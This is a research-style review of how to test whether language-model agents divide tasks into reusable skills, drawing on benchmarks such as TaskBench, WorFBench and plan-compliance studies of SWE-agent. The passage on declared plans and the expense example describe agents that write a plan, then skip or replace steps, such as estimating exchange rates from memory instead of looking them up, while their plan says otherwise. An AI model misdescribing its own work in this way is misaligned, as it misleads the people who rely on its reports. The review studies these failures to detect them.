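# Whether AI agents break tasks into reusable parts, and how to test it

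## What counts as a reusable component, and what counts as a fragment

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task over many steps instead of answering in one go. The model reads the current state of the work, reasons about it, takes an action such as running a search or editing a file, and reads the result. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write this loop as oₜ → rₜ → aₜ → oₜ₊₁, for observation, reasoning, action and next observation.

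Agents often begin a long task by writing a plan, which usually looks sensible, with named steps in a reasonable order. Many agents can also save a procedure, called a skill, after one task and load it for a later one. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports one million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. These figures show that people want reusable procedures, but they don't establish whether an agent's work divides into parts that remain useful after the task that produced them.

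Research on this question is new. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) audited 124 papers on skill collections that change over time, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026.

### An expense report, then some invoices

In one example, the expense task, a user asks an agent with access to their mailbox for last month's travel expenses. The agent has to find the receipts in the email, extract the amount from each, convert foreign amounts into euros and fill in a spreadsheet. A week later, in the invoice task, the same user points the agent to a folder of supplier invoices and asks for a message to the accounts department listing every invoice above 500 euros. This task involves no mailbox or spreadsheet, but the agent again has to extract amounts and convert currencies.

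A tool is a single operation that has a fixed interface and makes no decisions, such as the mail search, the exchange-rate lookup or the command that writes to a spreadsheet cell. The harness is the software around the model, which runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. The agent's trajectory is the full record of what it did and observed on the expense task. A subtask is a part of a task with its own goal and a recognisable start and end, such as converting the currencies. A plan is the list or graph of subtasks that the agent states or is given for one task.

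A skill is a procedure saved outside the model, as text or code, for use on later tasks. Suppose after the expense task the agent saves a file explaining how it got the amounts from the receipts: look for the grand total, skip the tax line, and note the currency and date. If the agent can still use that file when the invoices arrive, the file is a skill and part of the agent's skill library, the collection of skills it can search and load.

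According to *Extend Claude with skills* and *Agent Skills*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both store a skill as a folder with a file named SKILL.md. They load the skill's full instructions only when the task matches a short description or the user calls the skill by name. Both agents also help users write skills. Claude Code has a command that gets a software project running and saves the working steps for later sessions, and Codex has a built-in skill creator.

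Surveys tend to treat plans as disposable and skills as lasting. In *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe plans as single-use scratch-pads and skills as persisting from session to session. This is a fair description of the documents, but a step in a plan can recur after the plan is discarded. The agent may throw away its expense plan and still write "convert the amounts to euros" into next week's invoice plan, and do it the same way. Conversely, a file is in a skill library because somebody saved it, and the agent may never open it again.

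### Two readings of a fluent plan

Suppose the agent's plan for the expense task has four lines: find the receipts, extract the amounts, convert the currencies, fill in the spreadsheet. Each line may name a component, a clearly bounded part that the agent actually uses, that works in more than one task and that combines with other parts. Or the lines may be fragments. A fragment reads well, but either the agent does not carry it out or it is useful only in the task it was written for. Models train on vast amounts of human text, including many numbered procedures, so they can produce a plausible list of steps even when it has little to do with what they do next.

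A correct spreadsheet does not settle which reading is right. Here are some ways to get one:

- The agent carries out four separate steps, and the conversion step takes any amount, currency and date.
- The agent writes the four lines and then ignores them. It opens each email in turn, estimates the euro value without looking anything up, and types the figure straight into the sheet. The estimates happen to be close enough.
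- The agent carries out four steps, but its conversion step is a piece of code with last month's dollar rate written into it.

The totals agree in all of these cases, but only the agent with the general conversion step has something it can safely reuse on the invoices. The code with the fixed rate is arguably worse than nothing, because it will run without an error and return slightly wrong numbers. A wrong total is also weak evidence that the agent divided the work badly, since one unreadable scan will make the sum wrong however well the work was divided.

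### Older attempts to define a part

Researchers had to define what counts as a part of a course of action long before language models existed, and their work shows the same gap between the result and the structure behind it.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the standard reusable component is the option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define it as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs. The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there. Their example, open-the-door, can start only where there is a door, consists of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and ends when the door is open. Two options a and b combine into a new option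 ab, which runs a until it stops and then runs b. If a stops in a state outside b's initiation set, b does not run.

An agent that chooses among options still produces a sequence of single actions. Sutton and colleagues point out that any policy over options therefore determines a "flat" policy over single actions. Someone who watches only the actions cannot be sure which kind of policy the agent is using. One sign of options is that the action taken in a given state depends on which option is under way, and so on what happened earlier. That sign is not much help with a language-model agent, whose next action normally depends on a long history anyway.

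Hierarchical task networks come from automated planning, and the basic idea dates from 1974. In *UMCP*, Erol, Hendler and Nau gave the approach a formal semantics and a planning procedure that they proved sound and complete. The planner starts with tasks that are too big to do directly. It has stored methods, each of which describes one way to replace such a task with a network of smaller tasks. It repeats this replacement until only primitive tasks remain, which an agent can execute. Along the way, it uses routines called critics to find where the tasks interfere with one another.

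Erol and colleagues also distinguish having a house, which is a goal, from building a house, which is a compound task. Buying a house achieves the goal without doing the task. In the expense example, the goal is to have a correct spreadsheet, and the compound task is finding, extracting, converting and filling in. A tester who checks only the spreadsheet can tell whether the agent achieved the goal, but not whether it carried out the compound task.

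*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest ancestor of today's skill libraries, a system that solves small problems by writing programs and builds a library of functions as it goes. The system cycles through three phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve its current tasks, using the library it has so far. In the abstraction phase, it compares the solutions, rewrites them to expose what they have in common, and adds shared pieces to the library. In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network on replayed and invented problems to guide the next search.

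The rule for admitting a piece to the library is a rule about compression. The system looks for the library L that minimises

−log P[L] + Σₓ min −log P[x | ρ] P[ρ | L],

where x runs over the tasks and, for each task, ρ runs over rewritten versions of the program that solved it. The first term is the length of the library. The sum is roughly the length of all the solutions once they can call the library. So a piece has to pay for its own storage by shortening the solutions. Some made-up numbers show how this works. If the code for extracting an amount takes 40 lines and a call to it takes 1, then storing it for the expense task alone costs 41 lines where 40 would have done. Once the invoice task needs the code as well, the comparison is 42 lines against 80. A piece that serves one task in one place is a loss under this rule, which makes it about as crisp a definition of "fragment" as the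 older literature offers.

DreamCoder worked through 109 tasks on number lists and built a library of around 20 operations. One of the tasks was sorting. After six rounds of learning, a typical solution used five calls to library functions, and the system found it in under ten minutes. Rewritten in the system's starting operations, the same solution takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years. The two versions produce identical outputs, but they differ in how long it takes to find them and in what the system can solve next.

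### The 2026 definition of a skill

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to language-model agents in *SoK*. They define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R) and argue that all four elements are needed. The table applies their definition to a skill for extracting amounts.

| Element | What it does | In the receipts example | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, applicability condition | Takes the current observation and the goal, and returns yes or no | Is there a document with a price on it, and does the task need that price? | The skill cannot be matched to the right occasion |
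| π, executable policy | Takes the observation and the history, and returns the next action or another skill to call | Find the grand total, skip the tax line, read the currency and the date | Only a label is left, with nothing to run |
| T, termination condition | Takes the observation, the history and the goal, and returns finished or not | Stop with amount, currency and date in hand, or stop and report an unreadable document | The caller does not know when to carry on |
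| R, reusable interface | Gives the name, the inputs and what comes back | extract_amount(document) → amount, currency, date | Other programs and skills have no way to call it |

C and T correspond to the initiation set and the termination condition of an option. R has no counterpart in an option, because a higher-level policy picks options implicitly, whereas a skill needs a name and a signature so that an agent, another skill or an outside program can call it. The policy π may consist of written instructions, code, a trained controller or a mixture. π can also return another skill, so skills can nest. For example, a skill for preparing expense reports could call extract_amount for each receipt. In practice, C is often a score with a threshold rather than a strict yes or no. Jiang and colleagues add that the software that manages the agent may supply C and T, so the skill need not contain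 them.

Other definitions of a skill use the same letters for different things. Zhou and colleagues use S = (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R the supporting resources and C the conditions of use. They have no separate symbol for the judgement of when the work is complete. Badhe and colleagues use six elements, including the skill's intended effects, and their C and T stand for constraints and tools. Li counts six senses of "skill" in current papers: executable programs, natural-language lessons, SKILL.md packages, small trained add-ons to a model's weights, stored records of past cases, and labels for what an agent is supposed to be good at, so two papers that report on "skill reuse" may be counting different things.

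The four-part definition is the most convenient for testing because it makes the stopping point and the interface explicit, so a tester can check both. Jiang and colleagues call skills reusable, but the definition guarantees only that a skill has the form of something reusable. For example, an extract_amount skill that handles only one hotel chain's receipt layout has a condition, a policy, a stopping point and an interface, but it may never be useful again.

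### Five properties to test

Showing that something with the form of a skill is a full component requires evidence of five properties. Each is based on part of the definitions above, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

**Sound and repeatable division.** Each part's starting and stopping conditions set its boundaries. A division is sound if those boundaries fall in workable places, and repeatable if they stay there across runs. Planning to convert the currencies before extracting the dates is unsound, because the exchange rate depends on the date. The division is unrepeatable if the agent, given the same mailbox twice, lists four steps the first time and then merges extraction and conversion into one step called "process the receipts" the second time. Some variation is harmless, since competent people also divide the same job in different ways, and rewording a step doesn't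 change its boundaries. But the parts that are candidates for reuse need to keep the same boundaries, because a conversion step that is separate in one run and merged into another step in the next isn't stable enough to save.

**Execution of the named parts.** The policy π is what the agent does, which may differ from what it wrote in its plan. In the example, the plan contains the line "look up the exchange rate for the date of each receipt", but the trajectory contains no lookup. The model instead multiplied by a rate it had learned in training. The spreadsheet may be off by only a few cents, so the tester has to read the trajectory to find the problem.

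**Repeated use.** DreamCoder keeps a part when more than one task uses it, and this criterion applies the same rule to an agent's behaviour. The agent fails if it saves a skill for converting currencies after the expense task, then writes new conversion code from scratch for the invoices. Reuse can be direct, where the agent calls or copies the saved item unchanged, or soft, where it edits the item first. An agent that does the same expense report every month will open the same skill every month, so a raw count can overstate reuse across tasks. As Li notes, a high count also doesn't guarantee a benefit. An improvement after the agent loads a skill may come from the extra prompting rather than the skill itself.

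**Transfer to changed tasks.** A skill's condition C specifies where the skill should work, and it can be too broad. Suppose extract_amount takes the number after the word "Total", which worked on every receipt in the mailbox. On some invoices, "Total" is the sum before tax, and the amount due appears further down under another heading. When the agent runs the skill on one of these invoices, it gets the wrong number. A test that only counts repeated use would still pass this skill, even though it fails to transfer.

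**Combination with other parts.** Parts have to meet Sutton and colleagues' rule for joining options, which is that one must stop in a state where the next can start. Suppose extract_amount returns the text "12.340,50" exactly as printed on a Danish invoice, and the conversion skill reads the point as a decimal mark. An invoice for about 12,000 kroner, worth well over 1,000 euros, is then converted to less than 2 euros, so it falls under the 500-euro limit and never reaches the accounts department. Each skill would pass a test on its own, because the fault is in the interface R between them, which specifies an amount but not its format.

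The order of the five properties is also a sensible order for testing. A tester can compare plans before the agent acts, but needs a trajectory to check execution and more tasks or parts to check the other properties. The early checks also affect how to interpret the later ones. If the agent never carried out the conversion step in its plan, a good result on the invoices is no evidence that the step transferred.

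### Model, harness or author

Even if a part has all five properties, the model may not be the reason. If the harness gives the agent the expense task one step at a time, starting with the search and then the extraction, the trajectory will divide into four neat parts, but whoever designed the harness chose that division. The harness has a less obvious influence when the managing software supplies C and T, as Jiang and colleagues allow. The harness then determines when a skill starts and finishes, and the model controls only what happens in between.

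An agent's success with a skill may also be due to the person who wrote the skill. In *Agent Skills*, a post for the foundation that took over Anthropic's skill format in October 2026, Jones writes that a team's process and its idea of a good result come from the people who do the work. If an accountant wrote extract_amount, its success on the invoices mostly reflects the accountant's knowledge of where to find totals and which lines to ignore. The model still had to pick the right file and follow it. That ability is worth measuring, but it is different from finding the reusable part in the first place. For a related reason, Zhou and colleagues sort skills by whether they come from human experts, an agent's own past runs, the requirements of the task at hand, or existing documents and code.

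To separate the effects of the model, the library and the harness, a tester can change one and hold the other two fixed. For example, the tester can run the same model and library in a harness that imposes no steps, or keep the model and harness and replace the accountant's file with one that the agent wrote after the expense task. Comparisons between published systems seldom allow this, because the model, the tools, the amount of text the model can see and the scoring method often change together. Li therefore avoids ranking results from different papers unless they share a harness. Showing that the model itself breaks tasks into reusable parts requires these separate runs. A company that will only ever run the accountant's file in its own harness may need only the combined result.

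## Testing whether an agent divides a task soundly and the same way each time

How an agent divides a task takes the least work to test of the five properties, because the test needs only the agent's plan. The usual method is to compare that plan with a reference plan for the same task. Suppose the reference plan is A → B → C → D → E, where each arrow is a dependency, meaning the part before it must finish before the part after it can start. The agent's plan is A → B → C → F.

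The tester matches the agent's parts to those in the reference, then does the same for the arrows. Precision is the share of the agent's items that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's items that the agent found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

| | In the reference | In the agent's plan | In both | Precision | Recall | F1 |
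| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Dependencies | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The agent put A, B and C in the right order, but its dependency score is still the lower of the two scores. An arrow counts only if the parts at both ends are right, so one wrong part can disqualify two arrows. A lower dependency score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has trouble with order.

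### TaskBench and WorFBench

In *TaskBench*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) avoided writing a reference for each task by starting with the reference and generating the task from it. They built a graph of tools, with links showing which tool can follow which, and sampled small pieces of it: single tools, chains and branching graphs. For each piece, GPT-4 then wrote a user request that the piece would satisfy. The result was 17,331 samples in three domains. Because every part is a named tool, matching the parts only requires comparing names.

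GPT-4 was also the best of the models tested. The last column below shows the square of its score for parts, which is roughly the dependency score to expect if its only mistakes were wrong tool choices that occurred at random.

| Domain | Parts F1 | Dependencies F1 | Parts F1 squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI models on Hugging Face | 81.5 | 54.7 | 66.5 |
| Multimedia tools | 90.9 | 69.3 | 82.6 |
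| Daily-life services | 96.9 | 80.5 | 93.9 |

The real dependency scores are 12 to 13 points below that, so GPT-4 had some trouble with the links themselves. But some of the links marked wrong may be due to errors in the reference. The daily-life graph has 40 tools and 1,560 links, which is every possible ordered pair, so the order has to come from the written request. On branching tasks in this domain, GPT-4 scored 96.4 for tools and 42.0 for links. Three experts who checked 50 samples rated the match between request and reference at 3.66 out of 5.

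*Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares subtasks written in ordinary language instead of tool names. Its benchmark, WorFBench, has 2,146 test tasks, ranging from function calls to household chores in a simulator. To match differently worded subtasks in two plans, such as "find the receipts" and "search the mailbox for travel bills", the method turns each subtask into a vector, discards pairs with a similarity below 0.6 and picks the best one-to-one pairing of the rest. The chain score counts the longest run of matched subtasks in a valid order. The graph score counts the subtasks in the largest part of the graph that the two plans share.

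By that rule, the plan A → B → C → F gets 0.67 for its graph as well as its chain, because the rule counts parts, not arrows, and the shared piece contains three parts. TaskBench and WorFBench both use F1 scores for graphs, but their scores can't be compared directly.

GPT-4 averaged 67.3 on chains and 52.5 on graphs in WorFBench, even though it had generated most of the reference answers. It was given the correct actions when generating them, but not when taking the test. Qiao and colleagues conclude that language models are far from expert planners. Their training experiment suggests that the score also measures familiarity with how the benchmark divides tasks. After training on WorFBench examples, a small model, Qwen-2-7B, rose from 43.7 to 70.4 on graphs, well above GPT-4. On database tasks outside the training set, it scored only 48.7, compared with GPT-4's 54.4.

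The references aren't arbitrary, though, because dividing the chores the benchmark's way helped a much stronger model do them. GPT-4's score on the unseen part of ALFWorld, the household simulator, rose from 28.4 to 47.0 when Qiao and colleagues gave it the small model's plans.

Newer papers use the scoring method but report little about newer general-purpose models. *ComfyUI-R1* (2025), for instance, uses it to grade workflows for an image-generation program. No one seems to have published graph scores for the frontier models of 2026, and GPT-4's results are too old to stand in for them.

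### Many good ways to divide the same task

Suppose the reference for the expense task has four parts: find, extract, convert and fill in. An agent plans only three, which are to find the receipts, process them and fill in the spreadsheet. "Process" covers both extraction and conversion, so two of the agent's three parts match, for an F1 of 0.57. Neither of its arrows matches, because both touch "process", so its dependency score is zero. The plan is still workable. Low agreement with one reference shows little more than that the agent divided the task differently from whoever wrote the reference.

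*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares recordings of 48 human and 64 agent attempts at 16 office tasks. A language model split the recordings into steps, named the steps and matched them between workers, and the researchers corrected the matches. People working without AI tools shared 84.0% of their steps with one another. Agents and people shared 83.0% of their steps, almost always in the same order.

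Much of that agreement may come from the task description, so the result may be weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues note that the steps extracted from agents' recordings often just restate the user's instructions, even where the agent did something else. At the next finer level of detail, agents shared 34.9% of their steps with people who wrote programs for the job and only 7.1% with people who didn't. An agreement figure therefore means little until the tester has fixed the level of detail. The next thing to test is whether agents carry out the steps they name.

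One remedy is to use several references. Three or four people plan the task independently, and the agent is scored against whichever plan it matches best. The agreement among the people's plans gives a realistic ceiling for the agent's score. WorFBench already accepts up to 20 orderings of each reference, but they all contain the same parts, so they don't help an agent that merged two of those parts. More references also raise the score of a bad plan, so the tester should score a deliberately poor plan the same way.

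Another remedy is to check the boundaries between parts directly, without a reference. Each part gets a precondition and an end state, which correspond to a skill's applicability and termination conditions. For conversion, the precondition is that every receipt has an amount, a currency and a date. A plan that schedules conversion before the receipts have dates fails this check however it is worded, and the three-part plan above passes.

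*Task Decomposition-Guided Reranking for Adaptive Agent Skill Retrieval* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses such states to decide where a task naturally splits. The system places each candidate skill between the state where it can start and the state it produces. For each intermediate state i, it computes three sums of skill weights: In(i) for skills that finish at or before i, Out(i) for skills that start at or after i, and Cross(i) for skills that start before i and finish after it. Skills that finish or start further from i count for less. The state is a split point if In(i) and Out(i) are both greater than Cross(i).

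For example, suppose two extraction skills with weights 0.8 and 0.7 end at the state "all amounts extracted", a conversion skill with weight 0.9 starts there, and one "process receipts" skill with weight 0.6 runs across it. In is then 1.5, Out is 0.9 and Cross is 0.6, so the task splits at that state. Three such "process receipts" skills would raise Cross to 1.8 and remove the split. The boundary therefore depends on which skills are available as well as on the task.

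With the model DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the method scored 78.7 on unseen ALFWorld tasks, against 73.1 for the best rival way of selecting skills. That figure covers the whole selection method, so we can't tell from it how much the split points contributed. The system also judges states by comparing descriptions of them, whereas a tester with access to the spreadsheet can check the spreadsheet itself.

The most direct check is to have the agent solve each part on its own, with correct inputs. Wang and colleagues did something close to this after an agent got stuck looking for files in a data-analysis task. A person found the files for the agent, which then completed the analysis correctly. The division between gathering the data and analysing it was evidently sound, although the agent had failed the task as a whole. Parts that work alone can still fail to fit together, as happened with the Danish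 invoice.

### What people trade off when they divide a task

These checks can show that a division works, but not whether it is better than other divisions that also work. Research on human planning offers a criterion for comparing them. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people choose subgoals to reduce the computation needed for planning without making the result much worse.

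They model a task as a journey through a network of places. Going from a place s to a subgoal z has the value

R(s, z) = −(expected number of steps + expected planning time).

The value of a journey is the sum of the values of its legs when the journey follows the best sequence of subgoals. The value of a set of subgoals is the average of these values over all the journeys someone might have to make.

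A subgoal can greatly reduce the number of routes a planner has to consider. With three choices at every step, a six-step journey has 3⁶ = 729 possible routes. With a subgoal at the halfway point, the planner considers 27 routes to the subgoal and 27 from there to the goal, or 54 in all. A subgoal slightly out of the way adds a step or two to the journey, but the smaller search may still be worth it. The benefit depends on how the planner searches. A planner that wanders at random until it reaches the goal does worse with a subgoal, because it might have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

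Correa and colleagues tested this on 806 people, using 30 networks of eight places each. Participants practised finding their way around, then said which places they would use as subgoals. The planning-cost model predicted their answers better than the other theories of what subgoals are for. A simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes predicted them even better. The rule's choices are similar to the model's, so people may use something like it as a shortcut.

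One of the losing theories is that people divide tasks so as to describe all their solutions as briefly as possible, reusing the solutions to subtasks. This is close to DreamCoder's rule for building a library. In another, from *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, the planner groups neighbouring places into clusters, plans a route between clusters and works out the details only for the current one. Both theories predict regions, which the researchers had to translate into subgoals, and this may have put the theories at a disadvantage. The evidence is also limited to small networks and people's reports of their own subgoals.

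Subgoals are useful even in the planning-cost model, which assumes that people plan each journey afresh without reusing old solutions. An agent can therefore have good reasons to divide a task well even if it never uses any of the parts again, so a sound division is not evidence of reuse.

It is also a reason to doubt that human plans are good references for agents. If the best division depends on how the planner works, a language model's may differ from a person's. An agent's planning uses tokens, the units of text that a model processes and users pay for. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) found that existing methods of dividing tasks with language models trade performance against token use, and its system picks a method to suit each task. The model of human planning involves the same kind of trade-off, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether agents choose the subgoals it predicts.

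Such a test would be fairly easy to run. An agent could navigate the same 30 networks and name its subgoals. It could instead take the test from *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (Correa, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), in which people wrote programs that produced sequences of actions. The programs showed how people grouped the actions.

### Running the same task again

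To test whether an agent divides a task the same way each time, the tester runs the task several times from the same starting point and compares where the boundaries between parts fall. Locating each boundary by the state of the work, such as "all amounts extracted", helps because two runs may take different numbers of actions to reach that state.

An agent's runs can differ even when the model's temperature is set to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely next word. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, point out that tools can return different results, and that rounding and hardware differences can change the model's output even when the history is the same. One early difference can then change the rest of the run.

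Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. To score the similarity of each pair of runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. For example, if one run goes search, extract, convert, write and another goes search, extract, write, they differ by one deletion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

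The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments the agents passed to the tools agreed less, at 0.69. On deliberately vague requests, the figures fell to 0.79 and 0.52, though some of that variation is reasonable because a vague request can have several good answers. When two runs differed, the first difference appeared within two steps 60% of the time.

The 0.87 is less impressive than it looks, because even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, which left little room for runs to differ, and the models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current. Yagubyan also found that the more consistent combinations of model and task were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others. But he counted a run as correct only if it called all the required tools, so skipping one lowered its scores for both consistency and correctness.

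An agent can act consistently and still be wrong. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of agents that place medical orders, a Llama model running with almost no randomness changed its actions between runs in all 10 of the groups of runs that it passed at least once, but in only 1 of the 11 groups that it never passed. A tester should therefore score soundness and stability separately, and never let a high score on one make up for a low score on the other.

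Abichandani and colleagues propose a measure that covers the whole run. At each step it compares the actions of two runs and assigns a score of 0 if they mean the same, 1 if they conflict and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. It then adds up the scores, giving each step γ times the weight of the one before so that later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, two runs that conflict at the third step, have an unclear relation at the fourth and match at every other step get a total of 0.9² × 1 + 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 1.17. Using an estimate of this total as a training signal reduced run-to-run variation in seven of eight settings.

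The measure has a drawback for comparing divisions because it pairs actions by position, matching the third action of one run with the third action of the other. If one agent opens an extra email at the start, every later pair is misaligned, and the two runs look different even if they divide the work the same way.

### Rewording the task, and what to compare the result with

The next step is to reword the request without changing the task. The agent should divide "Put last month's travel costs in a spreadsheet, in euros" into the same parts as the original request. It should also use the same parts when the hotel has a different name or the emails arrive in a different order.

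*RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made five variants of each of 1,255 tasks and compared the resulting workflows with the one from the original instruction. Its graph score checks whether one step still leads to another, directly or through other steps. An agent that inserts "check the date" between extraction and conversion therefore still gets credit for putting extraction before conversion.

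| Instruction | AFlow | ScoreFlow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Paraphrased | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Extra requirements | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Heavy random noise | 0.65 | 0.49 |

AFlow searches for one workflow to serve a whole family of tasks, while ScoreFlow writes a new one for each request. Both produced differing workflows when rerun on the same wording, and paraphrasing lowered agreement by only another 0.11 and 0.08, respectively. Without those reruns, a tester would have attributed all of the disagreement to the paraphrasing. The row for extra requirements is harder to interpret, because a new constraint on resources or output format can be a good reason to change the plan.

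When Xu and colleagues added heavy noise to the instruction by randomly changing words outside the critical phrases, AFlow oddly became more consistent than it had been with the clean text. They suggest that it fell back on a generic workflow. A system that answered every request with "gather the information, process it, check it, report" would get a perfect score for stability, whether or not those steps suited the task.

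To catch this, the tester also needs to compare plans for different tasks. If two plans for the expense task agree at 0.85, and an expense plan agrees with a plan for booking a meeting room at 0.80, nearly all of the stability comes from a generic outline. The comparison task must share no real parts with the original. The invoice task would be a bad choice because it also needs extraction and conversion, so an agent that correctly reused those parts would look as if it were ignoring the task.

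A shuffled baseline shows how much agreement chance alone would produce. The tester keeps the number of boundaries in each run the same but moves them to random places. Suppose a run has 21 actions, so there are 20 places for a boundary, and the agent puts boundaries at four of them. If a boundary in another run counts as a match when it falls within one action of any of these four, up to 12 of the 20 places count. Random boundaries would then match up to 60% of the time, so a score of 65% could be barely better than chance.

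## Testing whether the agent carries out the parts it names

An agent can write the same sound plan on every run and then not follow it. The plan is evidence of how the agent divides its work only if it governs what the agent does. The actions must match the plan and also depend on it, so that a different plan would have led to different actions. A tester can check the match in a single trajectory, but has to change the plan and see whether the actions change to check the dependence.

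### Scoring a trajectory against a plan

The tester first breaks the plan into executable units, which are steps that should leave a trace in the trajectory. "Look up the exchange rate" is a unit, but "be careful with foreign receipts" isn't. If the plan is nested, only the lowest-level steps count. The units must come only from the written plan. The rubric in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) forbids the judge to fill gaps in the plan from the execution, since a plan reconstructed from the agent's actions will always match them.

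The tester then looks for actions and observations that match each unit. A remark in the agent's reasoning that it has converted the amounts doesn't count. Here is how this might look for the expense task:

| Plan unit | Evidence in the trajectory | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the receipts | A mail search finds nine, and the agent opens them all | Done |
| Extract the amounts | The agent records seven of the nine | Partly done |
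| Look up the exchange rate for each date | No lookup; the agent multiplies by a rate from memory | Replaced |
| Check the total against the card statement | No matching action | Skipped |
| Fill in the spreadsheet | The agent writes a row for every amount it has | Done |

If a partly done unit counts as half, the agent carried out 2.5 of its 5 units, or 50%. An extra mail search wouldn't lower the score unless it replaced a planned unit.

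Sometimes the agent states a new plan, for example by writing that the hotel sent no receipt and that it will download one from the booking site instead. The tester then scores its later steps against the new plan. If the agent departs from its plan without revising it, the tester keeps scoring it against the old one.

It also matters who wrote the plan. An agent that ignores an instructed plan, which someone else put in its prompt, has failed to follow instructions. If it ignores a plan it declared itself, it has misdescribed its own work, which bears more directly on whether its named parts are real. Of the two largest studies of plan-following, one covers instructed plans and the other covers declared plans, so their numbers measure different things.

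### Plans written into the prompt

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs. They ran it with the models GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small on real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: navigate the code to find the fault (N), reproduce the bug with a new test (R), patch the code (P) and validate the patch (V).

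Fixed rules assign each action to a phase. Editing the application's code is P, for example, and writing a test before any such edit is R. The compliance score then combines three fractions:

- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that appear at least once.
- Order is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so unplanned kinds of work lower it.

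The overall score is the cube root of their product. These made-up runs show how it behaves:

| Run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N, R, P, V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N, R, P, V, then the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| R, N, P, V | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| N, P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

The last agent scores 0.63 even though it never tested anything. The score also counts a phase as covered after a single action, so it overrates token efforts.

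With the standard plan, Devstral-small usually followed the phases in order, but it also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan doesn't ask for. The DeepSeek models often skipped phases or tried to reproduce the bug before looking at the code. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. Successful runs were clearly more compliant than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models.

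Liu and colleagues then removed the plan or altered it:

| Change to the plan | Effect on the number of bugs fixed |
| --- | --- |
| No plan | All four models fixed fewer; the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and large for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction phase | All four fixed fewer |
| No validation phase | GPT-5 mini fixed far fewer, DeepSeek-V3 slightly fewer |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer; Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which run them anyway, barely changed |
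| Summary added at the end | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 went from 191 to 196, a gain that disappeared once they allowed for random variation; Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed moderately fewer |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | All four fixed more |

DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to interpret because many of its runs broke down for reasons that have little to do with planning. It wrote malformed tool calls on 349 tasks when the plan lacked reproduction and on 413 when the plan included a summary.

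Agents given no plan still followed workflows of their own. Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced the bug, patched it and validated the patch. GPT-5 mini did much the same, often without reproducing the bug, while the DeepSeek models tended to navigate, patch and stop. Liu and colleagues attribute these workflows to training, though they didn't trace them to any training data. The harness and the bugs were the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models. A test that only compares actions with a plan can therefore mislead, because Devstral-small would have scored well on a plan it had never seen.

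Liu and colleagues also conclude that a poor plan is worse than no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left out the reproduction phase than when they had no plan. Omitting that one line evidently suppressed a step the agents would otherwise have taken, which is better evidence that plans govern behaviour than a high compliance score.

On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average, but this figure comes from only 31 bugs, the ones that at least one model could fix with the standard plan. Newer models may also follow instructions better than these four.

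### Plans the agent writes itself

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents choose a planning mode and write a plan to suit it. There were four modes:

- Predefined: a fixed list of steps.
- Sequential: a list that the agent may revise after each step.
- Hierarchical: goals broken down into subgoals.
- Search: several competing plans, from which the agent picks one.

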